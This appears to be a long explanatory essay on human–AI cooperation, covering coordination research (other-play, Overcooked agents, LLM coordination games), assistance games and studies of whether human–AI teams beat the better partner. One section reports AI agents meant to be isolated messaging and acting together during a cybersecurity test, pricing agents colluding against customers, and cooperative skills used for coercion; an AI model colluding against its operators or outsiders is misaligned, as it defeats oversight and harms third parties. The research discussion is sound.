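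Some forms of shared control already work without a physical link. In 2025, Jonathan Kao's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, combined input from a brain–computer interface with that of an AI system that inferred where the user wanted to move a cursor. With the AI system's help, one participant with paralysis hit 3.9 times as many targets and could move blocks with a robotic arm, which they couldn't do without it. These results come from a single patient, and the task still had positions and targets. The participant also couldn't feel the machine's share of the control, so they might have found it hard to distinguish from their own.

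A driver and a car can also cooperate on the plan instead of the steering. Flemisch divides driving into navigation, guidance and control, or roughly the route, the manoeuvre and the movement of the wheel. *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* compares a prototype based on the rider and horse with one called Conduct-by-Wire, in which the driver chooses a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and the car carries it out. Choosing a manoeuvre is closer to instructing an AI agent than shared steering is. However, a car has a short list of manoeuvres with well-understood results, whereas an instruction such as "make the introduction clearer" could lead to many different edits.

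The grey text that some editors show ahead of the cursor may be the closest equivalent to a light push on the wheel. It shows what the machine would write next, and the writer can reject it by typing something else. But the writer has to read it, which interrupts their own thinking, while a driver can feel the wheel without looking away from the road. A persuasive suggestion may also make the writer forget what they meant to say. De Winter and Dodou's worry about dependence could apply here too, though experiments on levers and lane keeping can't show that it does.

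Work on documents and plans can usually be paused, unlike driving. A writer and an assistant can take turns, compare versions and undo changes, so they have less need to act at the same moment. Traded control is therefore probably better for much office work, although it brings back the problems of supervision.

The rule about ability, authority, control and responsibility also applies outside vehicles. Suppose an AI agent can send emails in a manager's name. The manager is responsible for every message but cannot control one after it is sent. The company could have the agent hold important messages for approval, provided the manager has time to read them, or limit the agent to messages that would do little harm if wrong. The agent should also ask before repeating an action the manager has just reversed, a safeguard that MCAS lacked.

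## What makes an AI system able to cooperate?

A steering motor that gives way to its driver cooperates because engineers decided in advance when it should. They knew the task and knew that a driver would be holding the wheel, so they could write rules to fit. Often nobody can write such rules in advance, as when two driverless cars from rival manufacturers meet at a narrow bridge and neither company's engineers know how the other's car decides who goes first.

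Cooperative AI is research on systems that can find such an arrangement themselves. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out the programme and described its aim as helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. In cooperative automation, engineers supply most of the know-how-to-cooperate for one task, whereas cooperative AI aims for a more general skill that a machine could use with partners its designers never met.

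The two fields also differ in whose preferences count. Dafoe and colleagues call coordination "vertical" when one party has priority, as a driver has over a lane-keeping system, and "horizontal" when several parties' preferences all matter. Cooperative AI is mainly about horizontal coordination. It takes the parties' preferences as given, so the problem of aligning a machine's goals with its user's falls mostly outside the field. An assistant that fully shares its user's goals is an edge case, because the two have no conflict of interest. Yet most of the experiments with human partners study this case, and they show that a shared goal is not enough for successful cooperation.

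### Four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues group what cooperation requires under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and illustrate each with a small game.

Understanding what others want helps an AI system cooperate with them. Suppose two researchers are each choosing whether to work on problem C or problem D. The first strongly prefers C. The second is happy with either, as long as they work together, but picks D in the mistaken belief that the first will too. Both lose, which the second could have avoided by knowing what the first wanted. Similarly, a self-driving car that recognises that another driver urgently needs to cross several lanes can make room.

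**Communication.** Two hunters each gain 1 if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who tries it alone loses 1.2, and one who hunts a hare gets 0. Even if both know these payoffs, hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter is more than about 55% likely to join. One hunter can solve this problem by saying "stag", because if the other believes it, both do best by hunting the stag.

**Commitment.** When interests conflict, talk helps less unless the parties can commit to what they say. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each does best if the other swerves. Either can announce that they will drive straight, but the other has no need to believe it unless the first visibly cannot turn. Commitment can also help drivers cooperate. In heavy traffic, a car may open a gap for another only if the other can commit to moving on rather than staying in the lane.

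**Institutions.** In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 1.5 and leaves the other with −0.5, so in a single round each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A rule that fines defectors can change this. If the fine is 0.6 (a figure added here for illustration), defecting against a cooperator yields 0.9, compared with 1 for cooperating, and defecting against a defector yields −0.6, compared with −0.5 for cooperating. Contracts, reputations and traffic laws often work in a similar way.

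Dafoe and colleagues set out a research agenda and do not test whether a machine with all four would cooperate well. The last item describes the machine's surroundings more than its abilities. A car that merges cooperatively where the police enforce the rules might do badly where they don't, even with the same software.

### Why isn't skill enough?

Many of the strongest game-playing programs learned by self-play, playing repeatedly against copies of themselves. They later beat human experts they had never played against, so one might expect self-play to produce good partners too.

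Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why a program that plans for the other player's best move can do well in competition but badly in cooperation. In a competitive game, the program gets a better result than it planned for if its opponent makes a mistake. When the score is shared, a partner's mistake hurts both players. In one of their examples, the program picks a path that would be worth 8 if its partner also chose well, but the partner chooses badly and they get 1, the worst result available.

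Partners can fail to coordinate even when neither makes a mistake. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a game in which two players who cannot talk each pull one of ten levers. They get a reward only if they pull the same lever. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

An agent that trains with a copy of itself, a method called self-play, soon settles on one of the nine better levers and earns 1 every time. Another agent trained separately in the same way may settle on a different one. Because the nine levers are otherwise identical, two such agents match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 if both pulled the remaining lever, but self-play never leads to it because it pays less than the other nine when partners already match.

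Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, changes what the agent tries to maximise during training:

score = average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, J is their expected joint reward, and φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ can shuffle the nine equal levers but can't move the tenth, the only one that pays 0.9. Under this relabelling, an agent that always pulls the third lever has a partner whose choice can land on any of the nine, so it scores 0.11 on average. An agent that pulls the tenth scores 0.9, so agents learn to pull that lever during training.

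The choice is good only if the partner reasons the same way. An other-play agent would earn nothing when paired with an agent from ordinary self-play that never pulls the tenth lever. People might also coordinate using something outside the payoffs, such as which lever is nearest the door. Other-play is designed to ignore such labels because strangers may not share them.

Hu and colleagues then tried Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players see everyone's cards but their own and exchange hints. Agents from a leading self-play method scored 23.97 with the partners they had trained with, but 2.52 with agents from separate runs of the same method. Some agents had developed codes that agents from other runs misinterpreted. For example, one agent used a hint about a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another interpreted that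 hint as an instruction to play the second. Adding other-play raised the score with unfamiliar agents to 15.32.

Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with each of two bots. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. The gap is large for such a small study, but the bots' training differed in some other details, so other-play may not explain all of it.

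Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which is computationally hard to find. They instead train agents at successive levels, each of which learns to play well with the one below. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training all the levels at the same time. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), the agents learn the symmetries, including some that go beyond swapping labels.

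### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll and colleagues wanted a task that ordinary people would find hard to coordinate, so they built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it in a dish to earn shared points. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing, trained a model to imitate them, and then trained an agent to play with that model. They compared this agent with one trained through self-play and another trained with a small population of other agents.

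Sixty people each played with one of the three agents in five kitchens. The agent trained with the imitation of a human scored significantly higher overall than either of the others. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other agents in the remaining two. In some cases, a person paired with this agent outscored two people playing together.

In a ring-shaped kitchen, the other agents usually acted as if everyone would walk round in one direction, and they kept bumping into their human partner until the person gave way. The human-trained agent had a smaller advantage with real people than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learned to work around a partner that did not adapt. If so, the scores overstate how well the self-play agents cooperate, since the person was doing much of the adapting.

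Recording people to train an AI partner is expensive, so Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used varied artificial partners instead. In their method, Fictitious Co-Play, they trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved each one as a beginner, a half-trained cook and an expert. A final agent then learned to play well with all 96 versions. The separately trained agents had different habits, and the early versions stood in for people who were still learning.

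In a study of the Fictitious Co-Play agent, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with changing partners and said after every two games which partner they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soup on average than teams with any of the alternatives. With a simulated human partner, the agent's team made 10.6 deliveries per game if the agent had trained with beginners as well as experts, but only 4.7 if it had trained with experts alone.

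People also preferred this agent to every rival, although its lead over an agent trained with a human imitation was only just significant (p = 0.047). That rival's training drew on a handful of recorded games in each kitchen, so the comparison shows that easily generated variety can beat a little human data, but not that human data is useless. People also liked the agent trained with a human imitation better than one trained with a population of agents, though they delivered about as much soup with either.

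*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes. The person's partner, a Fictitious Co-Play agent, had learned to maximise deliveries regardless of what its partner wanted. It added onions anyway, which ruined the soup for both.

Later work has improved on these agents in the same game. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained on deliberately different conventions beat the average score people reached with an expert human partner. In *CooT* (2025), the agent uses a record of its partner's recent actions to adjust during play, so it doesn't have to train with every kind of partner.

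### Can language models coordinate with strangers?

Most of the cooking agents could only cook. A large language model has been trained on a great deal of information about people and conventions before it works with any partner, so we might expect it to cooperate better. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, using nine simple games for pairs of AI agents.

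In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog that a wall hides from Bob, and Bob has to say which it is. The pair gains 10 for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or off as a free signal, or give up 5 to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also end the game for a small, certain reward.

Signalling with the light is worth more, but only if both players read it the same way. If Bob always guesses, signalling beats the certain 5 from removing the wall only when Alice is more than 75% sure that he shares her code. Two agents that have never met have no basis for that confidence, so Alice should remove the wall.

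Many of the leading models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, decided that "on" meant cat after noting that it had no inherent reason to prefer either code. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" to mean dog and called this the natural convention. When told that its partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5% of games, compared with 75% before, although it had no consistent code to share with the copy. Translating the game into German also changed how some models played.

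Stronger models were not always better partners. Qwen3-14B, a small model, found the safe strategy, while a far larger model from the same family left the light on regardless of which animal it saw. Results for newer models were mixed. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often with more reasoning, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Another game also uses levers. One lever pays 1.01, slightly more than the rest, and a different one has a big red arrow pointing to it. Either choice works if both players make it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, and Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff, so they would have failed to coordinate with each other. Knowing what things mean gives agents more ways to coordinate, but it also gives them more ways to fail, because they may rely on different cues.

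Hayler and colleagues propose a short set of written principles that independent developers could agree to give their agents, such as not relying on a code when another would work equally well. These principles are a small institution in Dafoe and colleagues' sense. They reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. They also made agents too cautious in games where they could have built up a convention during play, because the agents kept taking the safe option.

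These games leave out people and almost all conversation, whereas a language-model assistant can usually ask its user questions. Assistants often don't, partly because developers tend to train them to give the best next reply. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded a model for how well the whole conversation was likely to turn out, which encouraged it to ask about unclear requests. In a study with 201 people, this raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. The gains are useful but modest, and they come from one-off tasks, so they don't show how well such an assistant would work with someone over months.

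### Learning the goal by helping

Asking people what they want takes time, and they can't always say. An assistance game makes the AI system's uncertainty about a person's goals part of the problem the system has to solve. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) developed this idea, though related work on hidden goals began earlier.

The game has two players, a human H and an assistant R, who act in the same world and receive the same reward:

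r(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the two players' actions, and θ stands for the goal. The human knows θ and the assistant doesn't. Both try to make the total reward over the whole game as large as possible, so the assistant has a reason to find out what θ is. It starts with a belief b(θ), a probability for each possible goal, and revises it after every action it sees:

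new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(a_H | s, θ)

The last term is the probability that a person with goal θ would have acted as this one did.

In the example of the cook who prefers tomatoes, using invented numbers, the assistant starts by assigning tomato soup and onion soup a 50% probability each. It assigns a 90% probability to a person reaching for a tomato when making tomato soup, and 20% when making onion soup. When the person picks up a tomato, the probability of tomato soup rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%.

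Suppose that fetching the right vegetable saves a minute and fetching the wrong one wastes three. If the assistant has a 50% chance of choosing correctly, helping would lose a minute on average, so it should wait and watch. If the chance that a tomato is right rises to 82%, fetching one would save about a quarter of a minute on average, so the assistant should do it. The Fictitious Co-Play agent had no step for weighing whether to help, because its training had fixed the goal in advance.

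An assistant's ability to cooperate depends on its model of the person. If a cook picks up a tomato only to reach an onion behind it, the assistant may draw the wrong conclusion about the cook's goal. A few more misleading actions could make it almost certain of that wrong goal, and it would then have little reason to wait or ask.

The calculation also grows very quickly, because the assistant has to plan over everything it might come to believe as well as everything that might happen. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that this is still too slow to do while a robot is working. Its method gives exact answers for a class of problems in which a single step resolves the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who learn over many rounds. Its algorithms can get close to 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward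 of the best joint strategy in hindsight. It proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such game, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

A worst-case limit of this kind doesn't rule out good results in practice. Earlier experiments mostly used small grid worlds with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used the building game Minecraft, where the assistant helps build one of about 10^400 possible structures without being told which. Their system learns to predict the person's next actions and the reward, and uses these predictions to plan. It did better than a carefully tuned standard learning method when both worked with a simulated person. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions to finish a building with its help. However, a half-built wall is a strong clue to what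 comes next, and few clues in office work are as clear.

### Cooperation at someone else's expense

An assistant that is good at working out what its user wants will also help a user who wants something harmful. If the user's goal θ is to cheat a neighbour, a better assistant will make the fraud more effective. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their own method does nothing to exclude a partner who intends to hurt others. Cooperative AI can't easily solve this problem itself because it takes preferences as given. Refusal has to come from elsewhere, such as limits that a developer trains into the model.

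An arrangement can also harm people outside it even when nobody inside intends harm. Imagine two shops that let AI agents set their prices. When the shops compete, each earns £100 a day. The agents discover that both shops do better at higher prices, and each now earns £130, while customers are £80 worse off in total. The agents have raised the shops' joint welfare by £60, which counts as success by the field's own definition if one looks only at the shops. Dafoe and colleagues cite arguments from economics and law that pricing algorithms may raise the risk of such collusion even without explicit communication.

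Agents can also coordinate against their operators' wishes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged messages and acted together during a cybersecurity test.

The four capabilities can also be used for coercion. Understanding others helps an agent find their weak points, and the ability to make believable promises also lets it make believable threats.

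Dafoe and colleagues raise most of these problems themselves. In response, they hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, and that the harm to outsiders is a side effect that will often be smaller than the benefit. They expect gains in coercive skill to largely cancel out, much as two evenly matched chess players remain so if both train hard. They also argue that larger and more inclusive groups, from single cells to states, have tended to do better in the long run than small predatory ones.

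The first two arguments depend heavily on capable agents being "widely shared". If only the shops have them, customers get the side effects and none of the benefit, and the effects don't cancel out. Agents that could find customers a cheaper seller or help them buy as a group would restore some of the balance. The historical argument is weaker because its count of successes leaves out the groups that larger ones destroyed along the way.

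Dafoe and colleagues also suggest favouring tools that help cooperation more than coercion. A contract that binds every party is probably safer than a device that lets one party commit alone, because that party could use it equally well to make threats. Strouse and colleagues propose using people's judgments to correct agents before release, and note that someone then has to decide whose judgments count. In the shop example, the shopkeepers would probably approve of the new prices and their customers would not.

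## Does a person add anything when the machine is better?

In the *Overcooked* experiments, a person paired with an AI cook sometimes outscored two people. This doesn't show that the person helped, because two AI cooks might have scored even higher. To find out, a researcher needs scores for the person working alone, the machine working alone and the two working together.

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 75% of cases correctly, a machine 90%, and the doctor with the machine's advice 85%. The pair is 10 points better than the doctor alone but 5 points worse than the machine. Complementarity requires the pair to beat the better of the two, but many studies of human-AI teams compare the pair only with the person.

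### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023.

The comparison uses Hedges' g to put different tasks on one scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the human-machine pair scored 2.3 points below the better partner.

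| Comparison | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better partner, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was stronger | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the machine was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

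The machine usually helped the person, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them alone. The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant.

One of the experiments shows why it matters whether the person or the machine is more accurate. It used the same set-up for several tasks, with a machine that was right 73% of the time. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, and the pair reached 69%, less than the machine alone. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, people alone were 81% accurate and the pair reached 90%, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, plausibly but without having tested it, that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

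The results behind the average varied widely, and nearly all of that variation reflected real differences between experiments. Using the better of two measured scores as the standard is also slightly harsh, because that score is partly better by luck. In over 95% of cases, the person saw the machine's advice and then made the final decision, so the results provide little evidence about other arrangements.

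The machines were also old by current standards, and few of them were generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, addressed this by analyzing 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out unusual experiments shrinks this loss to −0.20. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain.

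The fact that the machines were old is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss the earlier result. But only 171 of the 1,955 new comparisons included a score for the machine working alone, so most research on generative AI still can't show whether the person contributed anything.

### When does it help to override a better machine?

Simple arithmetic explains much of this pattern. Suppose the machine errs in a share e of cases. The person corrects a share r of those errors but also spoils a share f of the machine's right answers. The pair's error rate is then

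e − re + f(1 − e)

The pair beats the machine only if the person corrects more answers than they spoil, so re must exceed f(1 − e). Rearranged, this gives

r/f > (1 − e)/e

The right-hand side is the odds that the machine is correct, which are 9 at a 10% error rate and 99 at a 1% error rate. When the machine is the stronger partner, a pair that beats the machine also beats the person, so the condition is enough for complementarity.

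In this invented example, a reviewer corrects half of the machine's errors and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, a ratio of 10. The table shows the results over 10,000 decisions as the machine improves and the reviewer stays the same.

| Machine's error rate | Ratio needed | Machine's errors | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| 10% | 9 | 1,000 | 950 |
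| 5% | 19 | 500 | 725 |
| 1% | 99 | 100 | 545 |

With the same skill, the reviewer who removes 600 errors from the first machine's work adds 445 to the last machine's. Because the last machine makes few errors, the reviewer has little to correct and many chances to change a right answer to a wrong one.

The condition also means that, in each decision, the person should override the machine only if it is more likely to be wrong than right in that case. When the machine has a 1% error rate, a vague feeling of doubt is rarely enough. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example of evidence that is strong enough. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

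The calculation counts every error equally, but the required ratio changes if one kind of error matters more. Suppose that leaving a machine error uncorrected does 50 times as much harm as changing a right answer to a wrong one. At a 1% error rate, the required ratio then falls from 99 to about 2. This could justify a cautious human check on a machine that rarely misses a tumour, even if the check adds many unnecessary follow-up scans.

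### Seven groups of clinicians

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive a condition that amounts to the same inequality. They consider yes-or-no questions and person-machine pairs that keep any answer both partners agree on. Such a pair is more accurate than either partner alone exactly when the partner it sides with in a disagreement is right more than half the time, both when that partner is the person and when it is the machine. If the machine is more accurate overall, only the cases where the pair sides with the person need checking.

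The proof doesn't depend on how either partner reaches an answer, so it applies widely. But designers can't use it to work out how to get people to override the machine at the right moments.

Campagner and colleagues also counted how often clinicians in seven studies accepted or rejected a machine's advice. The clinicians first gave their own answer, then saw the machine's and made a final decision. The shares and ratios below are calculated from those counts.

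| Study | Machine's error rate | Errors corrected (r) | Right answers spoiled (f) | r/f | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart traces (ECG) | 30% | 29% | 17% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Endoscopy, risk of bleeding | 17% | 49% | 16% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Knee MRI | 20% | 66% | 20% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 19% | 39% | 10% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 20% | 63% | 10% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
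| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 27% | 42% | 5% | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Spinal X-rays | 22% | 86% | 11% | 7.7 | 3.5 |

The last three pairs did better than either partner alone. With spinal X-rays, for example, the clinicians alone were right 79% of the time, the machine 78% and the pair 88%. In all three cases the clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the machine, while in the other four the machine was more accurate. Five of the seven studies used simulated AI advice, and the colorectal and spinal studies used real systems.

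Campagner and colleagues' own counts suggest that the failures came from clinicians' reluctance to change their first answers, rather than from what the paper calls a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. In the knee study, the machine was right and the clinician's first answer was wrong in 284 cases, and the clinician kept the wrong answer in 238 of them. Only the clinician was right in another 223 cases, and they gave up the right answer in 21 of those.

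The clinicians therefore suffered much more from under-reliance (rejecting good advice) than from over-reliance (accepting bad advice), and the same was true in the other three failures. Asking for the clinician's answer first may have contributed to the under-reliance, because people can be reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given. This complicates design, because Campagner and colleagues mention the same order as a way to keep people from following the machine automatically.

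### When both make the same mistakes

A person can correct only the errors that they recognise. Let e_H and e_M be the error rates of the person and the machine, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both are wrong on the same case is

e_H e_M + ρ√(e_H(1 − e_H) e_M(1 − e_M))

Suppose a person and a machine are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only 4% of cases, so a perfect referee choosing between their answers would be right 96% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 12% of cases and the referee would be right 88% of the time. If the correlation is 1, they fail on the same cases and the referee can't improve on 80%. A person and a machine that learned from the same textbooks may therefore add little to each other's accuracy, because they may make many of the same errors.

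Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, try to calculate the correlation above which no referee can help. In their model, the person and the machine each give an answer and a level of confidence based on normally distributed evidence. The referee sees only these, and the model excludes discussion that leads to a new answer. They conclude that complementarity is impossible above a threshold correlation. When the partners are equally accurate and only slightly better than chance, this threshold is about equal to their accuracy.

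The formulas don't work for accurate partners. For two partners who are each right 80% of the time, the published formula gives a correlation threshold of 3.2, although a correlation can't exceed 1. The threshold is 0.8 in the accompanying explanation. Guo and colleagues note that the formula is exact only when the partners' accuracy is near chance.

They also give a minimum gain that depends on how much the partners differ in metacognitive sensitivity, meaning how well their confidence tracks whether they are right. If this difference is 1 and the better partner errs 5% of the time, the formula gives a minimum gain of about 20 percentage points, but accuracy can rise by only 5. The theory is therefore little help in deciding whether a person can add to a very good machine.

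The study paired 145 people's answers with those of 20 image-recognition models, 4,000 pairings in all. Pairs with correlations below the threshold gained 4.2 points on average over the better partner, while pairs above it gained 0.3, which could be chance. Among pairs below the threshold, a rule that weighted each answer by confidence was right 82.3% of the time, compared with 78.4% for always using the machine's answer. The rule may have done well partly because no person had to decide whether to accept advice.

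### Chess teams, then and now

Chess has the longest record of people working with a machine that plays better than they do. In 1998, Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, introduced "advanced chess", in which a player consults an engine (a chess program) during the game. Between 2005 and 2008, organisers held eight "freestyle" tournaments open to people, engines and teams of both. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that a human-engine team consistently took first place, even though the engines already played better than any human.

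As strong engines entered chess, the person's contribution shifted from choosing individual moves to managing the engines. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) recounts Kasparov's observation that skilful use of several engines could make up for weaker chess. It also cites a 2023 comparison of conventional, team and engine tournaments, which found that once strong engines took part, chess ability predicted results less well and skill at choosing, configuring and tuning engines mattered more.

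Shoresh and Loewenstein studied that management with simulated chess teams. One player, Maia, imitates strong amateurs, and the other, Leela, learned by playing against itself. When they disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves. Each team played 1,000 games against another engine, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

When the two players were about equal, Maia averaged 0.40 alone and Leela 0.35. With a very strong chess engine as manager, the team reached at most 0.50. With a manager that had only learned which player to trust in which position, it reached 0.54. The strong engine would have scored 0.94 playing its own moves, but as manager it probably chose moves that it could have followed up well and its weaker players could not.

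The gains shrank as the researchers made Leela stronger relative to Maia, and in the two most unequal teams neither manager improved on Leela alone. Another manager, which had the unfair advantage of being able to simulate the opponent's replies, still found moves by Maia that helped. The weaker player could therefore still improve the team's play, but a manager without that advantage couldn't tell Maia's few good corrections from its many bad ones.

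Ciancarini and Pareschi similarly argue that when the machine is far stronger, a person has far more chances to spoil its move than to improve it. This is probably right for single moves, though recent direct tests are scarce. They mapped 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026, and only seven assess how well people and machines complement each other.

### Radiology and medical diagnosis

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image.

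The second mistake makes people too confident when they agree with the machine. Suppose a radiologist starts at even odds, sees a shadow and judges the odds of disease to be 4 to 1. The machine, which has analyzed the same shadow, also gives 4 to 1. If the two judgments were based on independent evidence, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, or a 94% chance of disease. But if the machine used only what the radiologist saw, the odds are still 4 to 1, or 80%.

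People can rely heavily on a machine's advice even when it is wrong. In a 2023 mammography study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, also in the review, radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI system gave incorrect suggestions. In terms of the override inequality, they corrected less than half of its errors. Experience reduced the over-reliance but did not eliminate it. A better machine can also make people less careful. In a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, recruiters with high-quality AI evaluated CVs less carefully, and did worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect system.

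In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and physicians without it had 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. It could have raised the physicians' scores considerably, but they made little use of it.

The trial used written cases, in which someone had already questioned the patient and decided which facts to record, so the 92% doesn't mean that the model could replace a doctor in a clinic. GPT-4 is also an old model by now. In a 2025 comparison by Harsha Nori and colleagues, a newer AI system solved 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. But the physicians were generalists who could not search for information or ask colleagues, and the study came from the system's developer. It also compared the physicians with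 the system, so it can't show how well they would do together.

### Which designs help?

Most of these failures come from having the machine advise on every case and the person decide. A designer can instead route each case to whichever partner handles that kind of case better. Suppose a machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, 9 of them in 900 routine cases and 41 in 100 unusual ones. If a person who would get 25 of the unusual cases wrong decides all 100 of them, and the machine decides the rest, the total falls to 34 errors. This holds even if the person would do much worse than the machine on the routine cases.

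This works because the machine's error rate differs between the groups. The person would need a ratio of 99 to improve the routine cases by overriding, but only about 1.4 to improve the unusual cases, where the machine errs 41% of the time.

It is hard to recognise an unusual case in advance. In a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster when the work suited the machine. On a task just beyond the AI's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than consultants without AI. They apparently could not tell that the task was beyond what the AI could do.

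The wider evidence for routing is encouraging but weak. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues included only three experiments that divided a task in advance. Their average g was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that some division of labour was associated with better results, but the experiments also differed in many other ways.

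Another option is to collect independent judgements and combine them by a fixed rule, as in the image-recognition data. Stubbornness and fatigue don't affect the rule, and it can take account of overlapping errors. But the person has to judge every case without help, so the organisation saves no labour. It also needs enough cases with known answers to set the weights. For disagreements in research, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes that human-AI teams decide in advance when to seek independent judgements and when to settle the question with a physical experiment.

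A person has the clearest reason to override the machine when they have information it lacks. A doctor may notice, for example, that a patient is confused about which tablets they take, even though no record mentions it. But if the doctor can enter this into the system, it may be better to do that and run it again. The doctor then contributes more as a source of information than as a judge. This resembles the role that Woods complained of, in which the human fetches data for the machine. It is less objectionable if the doctor chooses what to look for, because noticing what matters is a large part of a doctor's skill.

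People may also get better at overriding the machine if they learn how their decisions turned out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Only 10 papers included conditions that gave participants the right answer after each case.

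| Condition | Average g against the better partner | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

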